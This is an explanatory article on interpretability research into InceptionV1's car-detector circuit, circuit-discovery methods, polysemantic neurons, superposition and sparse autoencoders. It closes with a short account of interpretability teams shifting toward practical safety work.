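Five units drawn at random from mixed4b would include the original three about once in 2.2 million draws. That comparison makes the result look stronger than it is, because any method that favours units active on car photographs will tend to find wheel and window detectors. The search supports the choice of the three units more than the claim that they are enough. The two extra units in mixed4b may be inputs that the diagram left out, and the four in mixed4c show that 4c:447 isn't the only unit in its layer that responds to cars.

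The researchers chose the number five. The program would return five units per layer whether the real circuit had two or fifty, and Rajaram and colleagues name this fixed structure as the method's main limitation. The score also summarizes each later unit's activity over the whole image, so it can identify a window detector as important without showing how the effect of windows depends on their position. The evidence that windows count in favour of a car at the top and against it at the bottom still comes from the weight maps.

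To test whether the units they had found affect the network's output, Rajaram and colleagues ran the network on pictures of sports cars, replaced the activity along every path in the circuit with activity from a photograph of bananas, and measured how much the output probabilities changed. The change was larger than for circuits chosen by weight size, by influence on the car categories' scores, or at random. This is causal evidence from the original InceptionV1, but it concerns the enlarged circuit as a whole and doesn't isolate the contribution of the original four units.

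### When large weights pick the wrong units

A separate experiment by the same team seems at first to count against the 2020 circuit. Rajaram and colleagues built a dataset called CatFish, in which each image contains two objects on a plain background, such as a tabby cat and pajamas. They combined ten ImageNet categories into 20 pairs and fine-tuned (further trained) InceptionV1 to name the pair. Because each pair consisted of two known concepts, they could predict the effect of removing one from the network. A network that can no longer detect tabbies should fail on tabby–pajama images but still recognize a shopping cart with pajamas.

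For each concept, they selected units in the last three layers in four ways: with their own method, by highest activity, by largest weights and at random. They set the selected units in the first of these layers to zero, then restored every unselected unit in the next layer to its normal value so that the change reached only the selected ones. This cuts the connections inside the proposed circuit without changing the rest of the network.

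Cutting the circuits chosen by weight size barely affected accuracy, about the same as cutting random ones. Cutting those chosen for their most active units had a clear effect, and cutting those chosen by Cross-Layer Attribution had a much larger one. As predicted, after the researchers cut the sports-car circuit and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, the network was about equally likely to choose any of the categories that included a loafer.

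Weight size has a serious problem as an automatic selection rule, because a unit can have large weights and still be inactive on every picture of a tabby, so setting it to zero changes nothing for those pictures. High activity can also be an unreliable guide, since many of the units that responded strongly to a concept had little influence on the answer.

The CatFish result doesn't refute the car circuit. The test used a fine-tuned network and layers beyond mixed4c. OpenAI's team had also used pictures to check what the car detector and its inputs respond to, which is more careful than relying on the largest weights. But the result does mean that a large weight alone is weak evidence that an input matters.

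### From units to connections

Researchers now test a proposed circuit, usually one found by a program, by intervening in the network. Most of these tests remove units, so they don't show whether the proposed connections between units are right. A diagram of the car circuit could include the correct window detector and still be wrong about how it affects the car detector.

Kwon, Lee and Choi, in *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), start from a single photograph and look for several circuits, each for a different concept in the image. They begin with units that the photograph excites unusually strongly and follow their connections forward. To connect two units, their method requires high values on two scores:

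- The sensitivity score measures how much the later unit's activity falls when the earlier unit is set to zero.
- The semantic flow score is the share of the earlier unit's most exciting images that also strongly excite the later one.

In ResNet-50, this approach found a "wheel" concept that tanks, minibuses and moving vans have in common.

Kwon and colleagues set all the units in the discovered circuits to zero and measured the network's output scores for 100 random ImageNet images. In ResNet-50, the average score fell from 17.17 to 6.41. Removing the same number of units at random lowered it only to 15.66, and removing units from outside the circuits lowered it to 16.12. The contrast was much smaller in MobileNetV3, a compact network designed for phones, where the average was 12.95 without the circuits and 15.01 after removing units at random.

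They also tested connections, but only in ResNet-50's last block of layers. Performance fell when they removed connections starting with the highest-ranked, and improved when they added them back in the same order. Rajaram and colleagues' method produced slightly steeper curves, which suggests that it ranked the most important connections a little better. Kwon and colleagues argue that their own method has the advantage of separating the concepts instead of merging them into one circuit.

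These scores would miss part of the 2020 car circuit. The sensitivity score sets any rise in activity to zero, so it ignores inhibition. It could detect that windows excite the car detector, but not that windows in the wrong place suppress it. The overlap requirement could also exclude part of the circuit. If a wheel detector responds most strongly to bicycles, the images that activate it most will have little in common with the car detector's, even if wheels are essential to recognizing a car.

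*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) looks for circuits in vision transformers, a newer kind of image model in which components called attention heads and MLP blocks add their results to a shared stream of information. It defines a circuit as a set of connections between these components. For each photograph, the researchers use a copy in which the object has been replaced by plausible background. They test a connection by replacing its signal with the one from the edited copy, and discard the connection if the score for the correct category hardly changes.

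The final test extends Hamblin and colleagues' question about the car unit to whole categories. The researchers keep the normal signals in the circuit's connections, replace the signals in all the others with those from the image without the object, and measure how often the model still gets the category right. On ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, accuracy stayed nearly perfect when the circuit contained fewer than 10% of the connections. The strongest competing method needed about ten times as many for similar accuracy.

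Hamblin and colleagues had already pruned individual kernels, and Kwon and colleagues had removed and restored connections, so Żukowska and colleagues are too broad when they write that earlier vision research had considered only circuits made of neurons. Their work is stricter than those earlier studies because it checks whether the chosen connections are sufficient by themselves. It is also coarser than the car diagram because its connections run between large components. It can therefore identify a route that the model needs for a category, but not what that route computes.

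Researchers could test 4c:447 in a similar way. They could leave the window, wheel and body inputs unchanged, replace the other 509 inputs with their values from a photograph with the car edited out, and measure how much of the response remained. Neither Olah and colleagues nor Rajaram and colleagues report this experiment.

More than one set of inputs may be able to drive the car detector. When Żukowska and colleagues repeated their circuit search for the same category with different photographs, they found similar circuits that shared 60% to 80% of their combined connections. They attribute the differences to redundancy, meaning that several overlapping routes can do the same job. If the car detector has similar backups, its window, wheel and bodywork inputs could be enough to make it fire for cars without being necessary.

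## How the car signal is spread over dog-detecting neurons

Olah and colleagues found that in mixed4d, the layer after the car detector 4c:447, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that seem mainly to detect other things, particularly dogs. It does not build a better car detector there, as one might expect from the way early dog-head detectors lead to later ones.

They inferred this from the weights and from pictures of the neurons, and didn't report removing the mixed neurons to see whether the network then fails on cars. The automatic search by Rajaram and colleagues later found five units in mixed4d that respond selectively to car features. The two findings are compatible, because a neuron can respond selectively to car features in car photographs and still fire for dogs in other photographs. But together they leave unclear how evenly the car signal is spread.

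### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

InceptionV1's best-known polysemantic neuron, 4e:55, is one layer after mixed4d and fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its feature visualizations show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things, so Olah and colleagues reject the idea that it detects some subtle property that cats and cars share.

The final dog-head detectors also respond to two kinds of input, left-facing and right-facing heads, but both are dog heads. Researchers call such neurons multifaceted, a term from 2016 work by Nguyen and colleagues. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the earliest known example of a polysemantic neuron in machine learning to the same work. Neuroscientists study a related phenomenon in the brain called "mixed selectivity".

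Polysemantic neurons make circuits much harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which researchers can't consider separately.

Superposition is one explanation for such neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, define it as representing more features than a layer has dimensions, which here means neurons. Researchers can observe polysemanticity in a single neuron, but superposition is a claim about a whole layer. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the claim requires evidence that the features' directions are not at right angles and that a stated method can recover the features. Researchers must also recover more features than the layer has neurons to show that it holds that many. Labels for individual neurons don't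 establish any of this. Olah and colleagues had labels and weights for mixed4d but did not count the features in its 528 neurons.

### Five features in four neurons

An invented example shows how a layer could store a car without a car neuron. Four neurons each detect a different dog feature, and a car adds 0.5 to all of them. A neuron in the next layer then tries to recover the car:

$$a_i=\text{dog}_i+0.5\,\text{car},\qquad \text{car readout}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(0.5\sum_{i=1}^{4}a_i-0.5\Big).$$

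| Present | Activity of the four neurons | Car readout |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One dog feature | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Two dog features | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Car and one dog feature | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |

The four neurons represent five features. The readout can distinguish a car from a single dog feature, but not from two dog features together.

Different weights wouldn't solve this. The car's pattern lies halfway between (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), so any weighted sum gives the car the average of the scores for those two pairs. One of the pairs must therefore score at least as high as the car, so a single neuron that fires for the car will also fire for that pair.

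The scheme therefore needs dog features that rarely occur together. Detectors for four different breeds might work, but detectors for a snout, an ear, a coat and a leg would fail because an ordinary dog would activate all four and register as a car.

Olah and colleagues state a different condition, that cars and dogs should rarely occur together, because they focus on recovering the dog feature. In the example, a later neuron could subtract 0.5 from *a*<sub>1</sub> so that a car alone doesn't register as a dog. The result would then be 0.5 for a dog alone but 1 for a dog leaning out of a car window.

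Spreading the car signal over more neurons reduces the confusion between dogs and cars. Suppose the car adds 1/√*N* to each of *N* neurons, and the readout multiplies each neuron's value by 1/√*N*. Before any threshold, the car scores 1 and *k* dog features score *k*/√*N*. With four neurons, two dog features match the car's score, but with 100 neurons it takes ten. This reflects the geometric fact, cited by Olah and colleagues, that an *n*-dimensional space has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles.

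### Whether the mixing is deliberate

Olah and colleagues conclude that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". A network has no intentions, so this means that training favours the mixture because it is useful. Their argument relies on the order of the layers. The network already has a pure car neuron in mixed4c, and it mixes the car signal with other features afterwards. Mixed neurons would be hard to avoid if the network could only detect cars and dogs through one intertwined process. Unit 4e:55 alone can't support this argument, because it shows only the finished mixture.

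The proposed benefit is that the network saves neurons for more important tasks. Elhage and colleagues tested whether training can produce such savings in a network small enough to understand completely. It compresses a list of features *x* into a shorter list *h* = *Wx*, then tries to restore the original:

$$x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx+b).$$

Each feature is zero with a chosen probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training penalizes errors on important features more heavily. With 20 features and five hidden dimensions, a model without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The model with the ReLU did the same when features were always present. As features became rarer, it began to store extra features in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones.

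The simplest overlap puts two features in opposite directions along one dimension, so that *h* = *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>. ReLU(*h*) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−*h*) recovers the second, provided only one is present. If both equal 1, they cancel and the network loses both. If each appears independently in one image out of 100, both appear together in only one image out of 10,000. A negative constant *b* removes small amounts of interference, as the −0.5 does in the car readout.

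These experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition when it helps the network do its task. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how far the results generalize to real networks. Their small network was also trained to reproduce every feature, while InceptionV1 was trained only to name the object in a photograph, so it is harder to establish how useful it is to keep a separate car signal in mixed4d.

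*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) shows that polysemantic neurons can also form by accident, even when a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. The weights are random before training, so one neuron may happen to match both dogs and cars slightly better than any other neuron does. Training then strengthens both matches, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity can preserve them.

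Such coincidences needn't be rare. If each feature starts out closest to a random neuron, any two features share the same neuron with probability 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of neurons. For 256 features and 256 neurons, that gives about 128 overlapping pairs on average, though training may separate some of them. The same number of features in 4,096 neurons would still give about eight.

The mixture could still be accidental even though mixed4c has a pure car neuron, because each layer starts with its own random weights. Cars and dogs seldom appear together, but this doesn't favor either explanation, because training puts little pressure on the network to separate features that rarely interfere, whether they came to share a neuron by chance or because neurons were scarce. The spread of the car signal over several neurons fits superposition somewhat better, since the simplest accident would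 put both features on one neuron.

Widening mixed4d and retraining the network would be a more direct test. If features are mixed only because the layer has too few neurons, the mixing should disappear once every useful feature can have its own neuron. If the overlaps are accidental, they should become less common as the layer widens but not stop abruptly.

A related experiment led Nick Cammarata, one of the original authors and now at the interpretability company Goodfire, to change his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He blames architectural problems that made the later layers "overflow", and weak tools that made those layers look harder to interpret than they were. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with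 the same model size and training data, 99–100% were.

This strongly challenges the idea that a network of this size must mix unrelated features to work. But the figure is for the last layer and doesn't by itself explain the dog neurons in mixed4d. Cammarata presents the larger argument, that networks in general are already readable, as a working hypothesis.

### Separating terriers from metal cylinders

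A polysemantic neuron might be detecting something shared by the apparently unrelated images that activate it. Hamblin and colleagues tested this with their pruning method. If one shared feature explains the neuron's responses, keeping only the connections needed for one category should also preserve its response to the other. If the neuron combines separate detectors, pruning should be able to remove one response and keep the other.

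They looked for neurons whose most strongly activating images formed distinct clusters based on the activity of the rest of the layer. One was filter 9 in the fifth convolutional layer of the AlexNet they had trained to have few large weights. It responded strongly to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines.

The team scored the kernels leading to this filter twice, once on the terrier images and once on the cylinders. For each category, they pruned the network to 70 levels, keeping between 50% and 0.5% of the kernels, and measured how far the filter's response moved from its original value at each level. As pruning increased, the terrier circuit's responses to cylinders deteriorated before its responses to terriers, and the cylinder circuit showed the reverse. The two circuits used much the same kernels in the first layer, which detects simple patterns such as edges, but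 differed more in later layers.

Any two sets of images might yield somewhat different circuits, so Hamblin and colleagues ran a control. They pooled the terrier and cylinder images, split them at random into two halves, and extracted a circuit for each half. This time, each circuit preserved the responses to the other half as well as to its own, and the kernels overlapped heavily in every layer. The separation therefore came from the difference between terriers and cylinders. They got a similar result for a filter that detects monkey faces and written text.

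But related features can also have separate circuits. The same team examined a detector for concentric circles and extracted circuits for arcs at two different angles. These shared less than 10% of their kernels, even though both arcs are parts of a circle. The left and right pathways of the dog-head circuit might separate just as easily. The terrier experiment is evidence against a single hidden feature, but calling terriers and cylinders unrelated is a human judgment. The experiment also doesn't show whether the network combined them to save neurons or by accident.

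### Undoing the mixture with sparse autoencoders

If a layer does store features in overlapping directions, researchers need to find those directions before they can read its circuits. A sparse autoencoder tries to learn them from the layer's activity. It approximates each activity vector *x* as

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

where *d<sub>i</sub>* is the direction of feature *i* and *f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) ≥ 0 is how active the feature is. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalizes the total activity of the features.

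In the four-neuron example, the autoencoder could represent a car as half a unit of each of the four dog features, for a total activity of 2. If it learns a separate car direction, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), it can represent the car as one unit of that feature, for a total of 1, so the penalty is lower. But a standard autoencoder calculates each *f<sub>i</sub>* with one weighted sum and a ReLU, so two dog features at once could still activate the car feature when there is no car.

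*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used this method to extract many interpretable features from a small language model. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) then applied it to InceptionV1, where Olah's team had first encountered the problem, by training autoencoders on the network's first five major layers, from conv2d0 to mixed3b.

The curve detectors in mixed3b were a good test because the 2020 team had measured them carefully and they left gaps at some angles. Gorton's autoencoder found features that closely matched the known detectors and others that filled several of the gaps. The new features responded as expected to drawn curves of different angles and sizes.

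Gorton also split some neurons with mixed responses. Neuron 3b:359 responds to curves in two very different orientations, and the autoencoder divided it mainly into one feature for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. In these, the double-curve feature was weaker and the single-curve features were stronger. This supports the suspicion but also shows that the features an autoencoder finds depend partly on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton presented these results as examples and did not try to show how often the method succeeds.

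Later layers are more relevant to the car signal. Gorton also published a preliminary study of mixed5b, the last layer before the classifier. According to Bozoukov's summary, Gorton found interpretable features among the layer's polysemantic neurons and a circuit connecting mixed5a to mixed5b.

Bozoukov's autoencoder for mixed4d had 16 times as many features as neurons. He describes colour features, parts of animals and particular dog breeds, but no car feature. He gives examples rather than a full catalogue, so this doesn't show that the car feature is missing. No published autoencoder study appears to have recovered the car feature from mixed4d. To confirm the 2020 account, a researcher would need to find a car direction that draws on the dog neurons, check that 4c:447 feeds it, and show that later layers use it.

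Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has raised the more basic objection that a network's activity need not consist of discrete features. In mixed4d, the activity that cars produce might vary continuously with shape, shine and viewing angle, with no single "car" feature. A sparse autoencoder would still produce a list of features, because that is the only kind of output it can give. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the network itself uses those features.

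### The hope of reading a whole network

Even with a correct list of features, some weights would be hard to interpret. In the four-neuron example, suppose a later neuron detects the first dog feature through a weight of 1 from *a*<sub>1</sub>. Because a car adds 0.5 to *a*<sub>1</sub>, the later neuron also has an effective weight of 0.5 from cars, although this connection serves no purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights and consider them a central problem in moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to understanding its circuits in general.

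By then, some leading teams were giving up full reverse-engineering as their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), including Smith, announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from that goal to choosing practical safety problems and measuring progress on them.

Cammarata has drawn the opposite conclusion from his work on InceptionV1. If neurons are already meaningful, researchers can study a network directly, without training an autoencoder to untangle it. Goodfire has extended the argument to language models. According to a summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. This suggests that relatively few neurons matter at a time, which would make circuits easier to trace.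 It doesn't show that people can understand what those neurons do.

Anthropic, the AI company where Olah continued this research, has also changed its research priorities. Its interpretability team had long aimed to break models into interpretable components and explain how these produce behaviour, much as "Zoom In" had proposed for InceptionV1. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* reported that such a complete account had proved difficult. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards work that could help with AI safety immediately or within six to 18 months.

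Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Developers need to investigate misbehaviour in models they already use. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may reveal less. The team now has more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language than tracing all its mechanisms. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these translations, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
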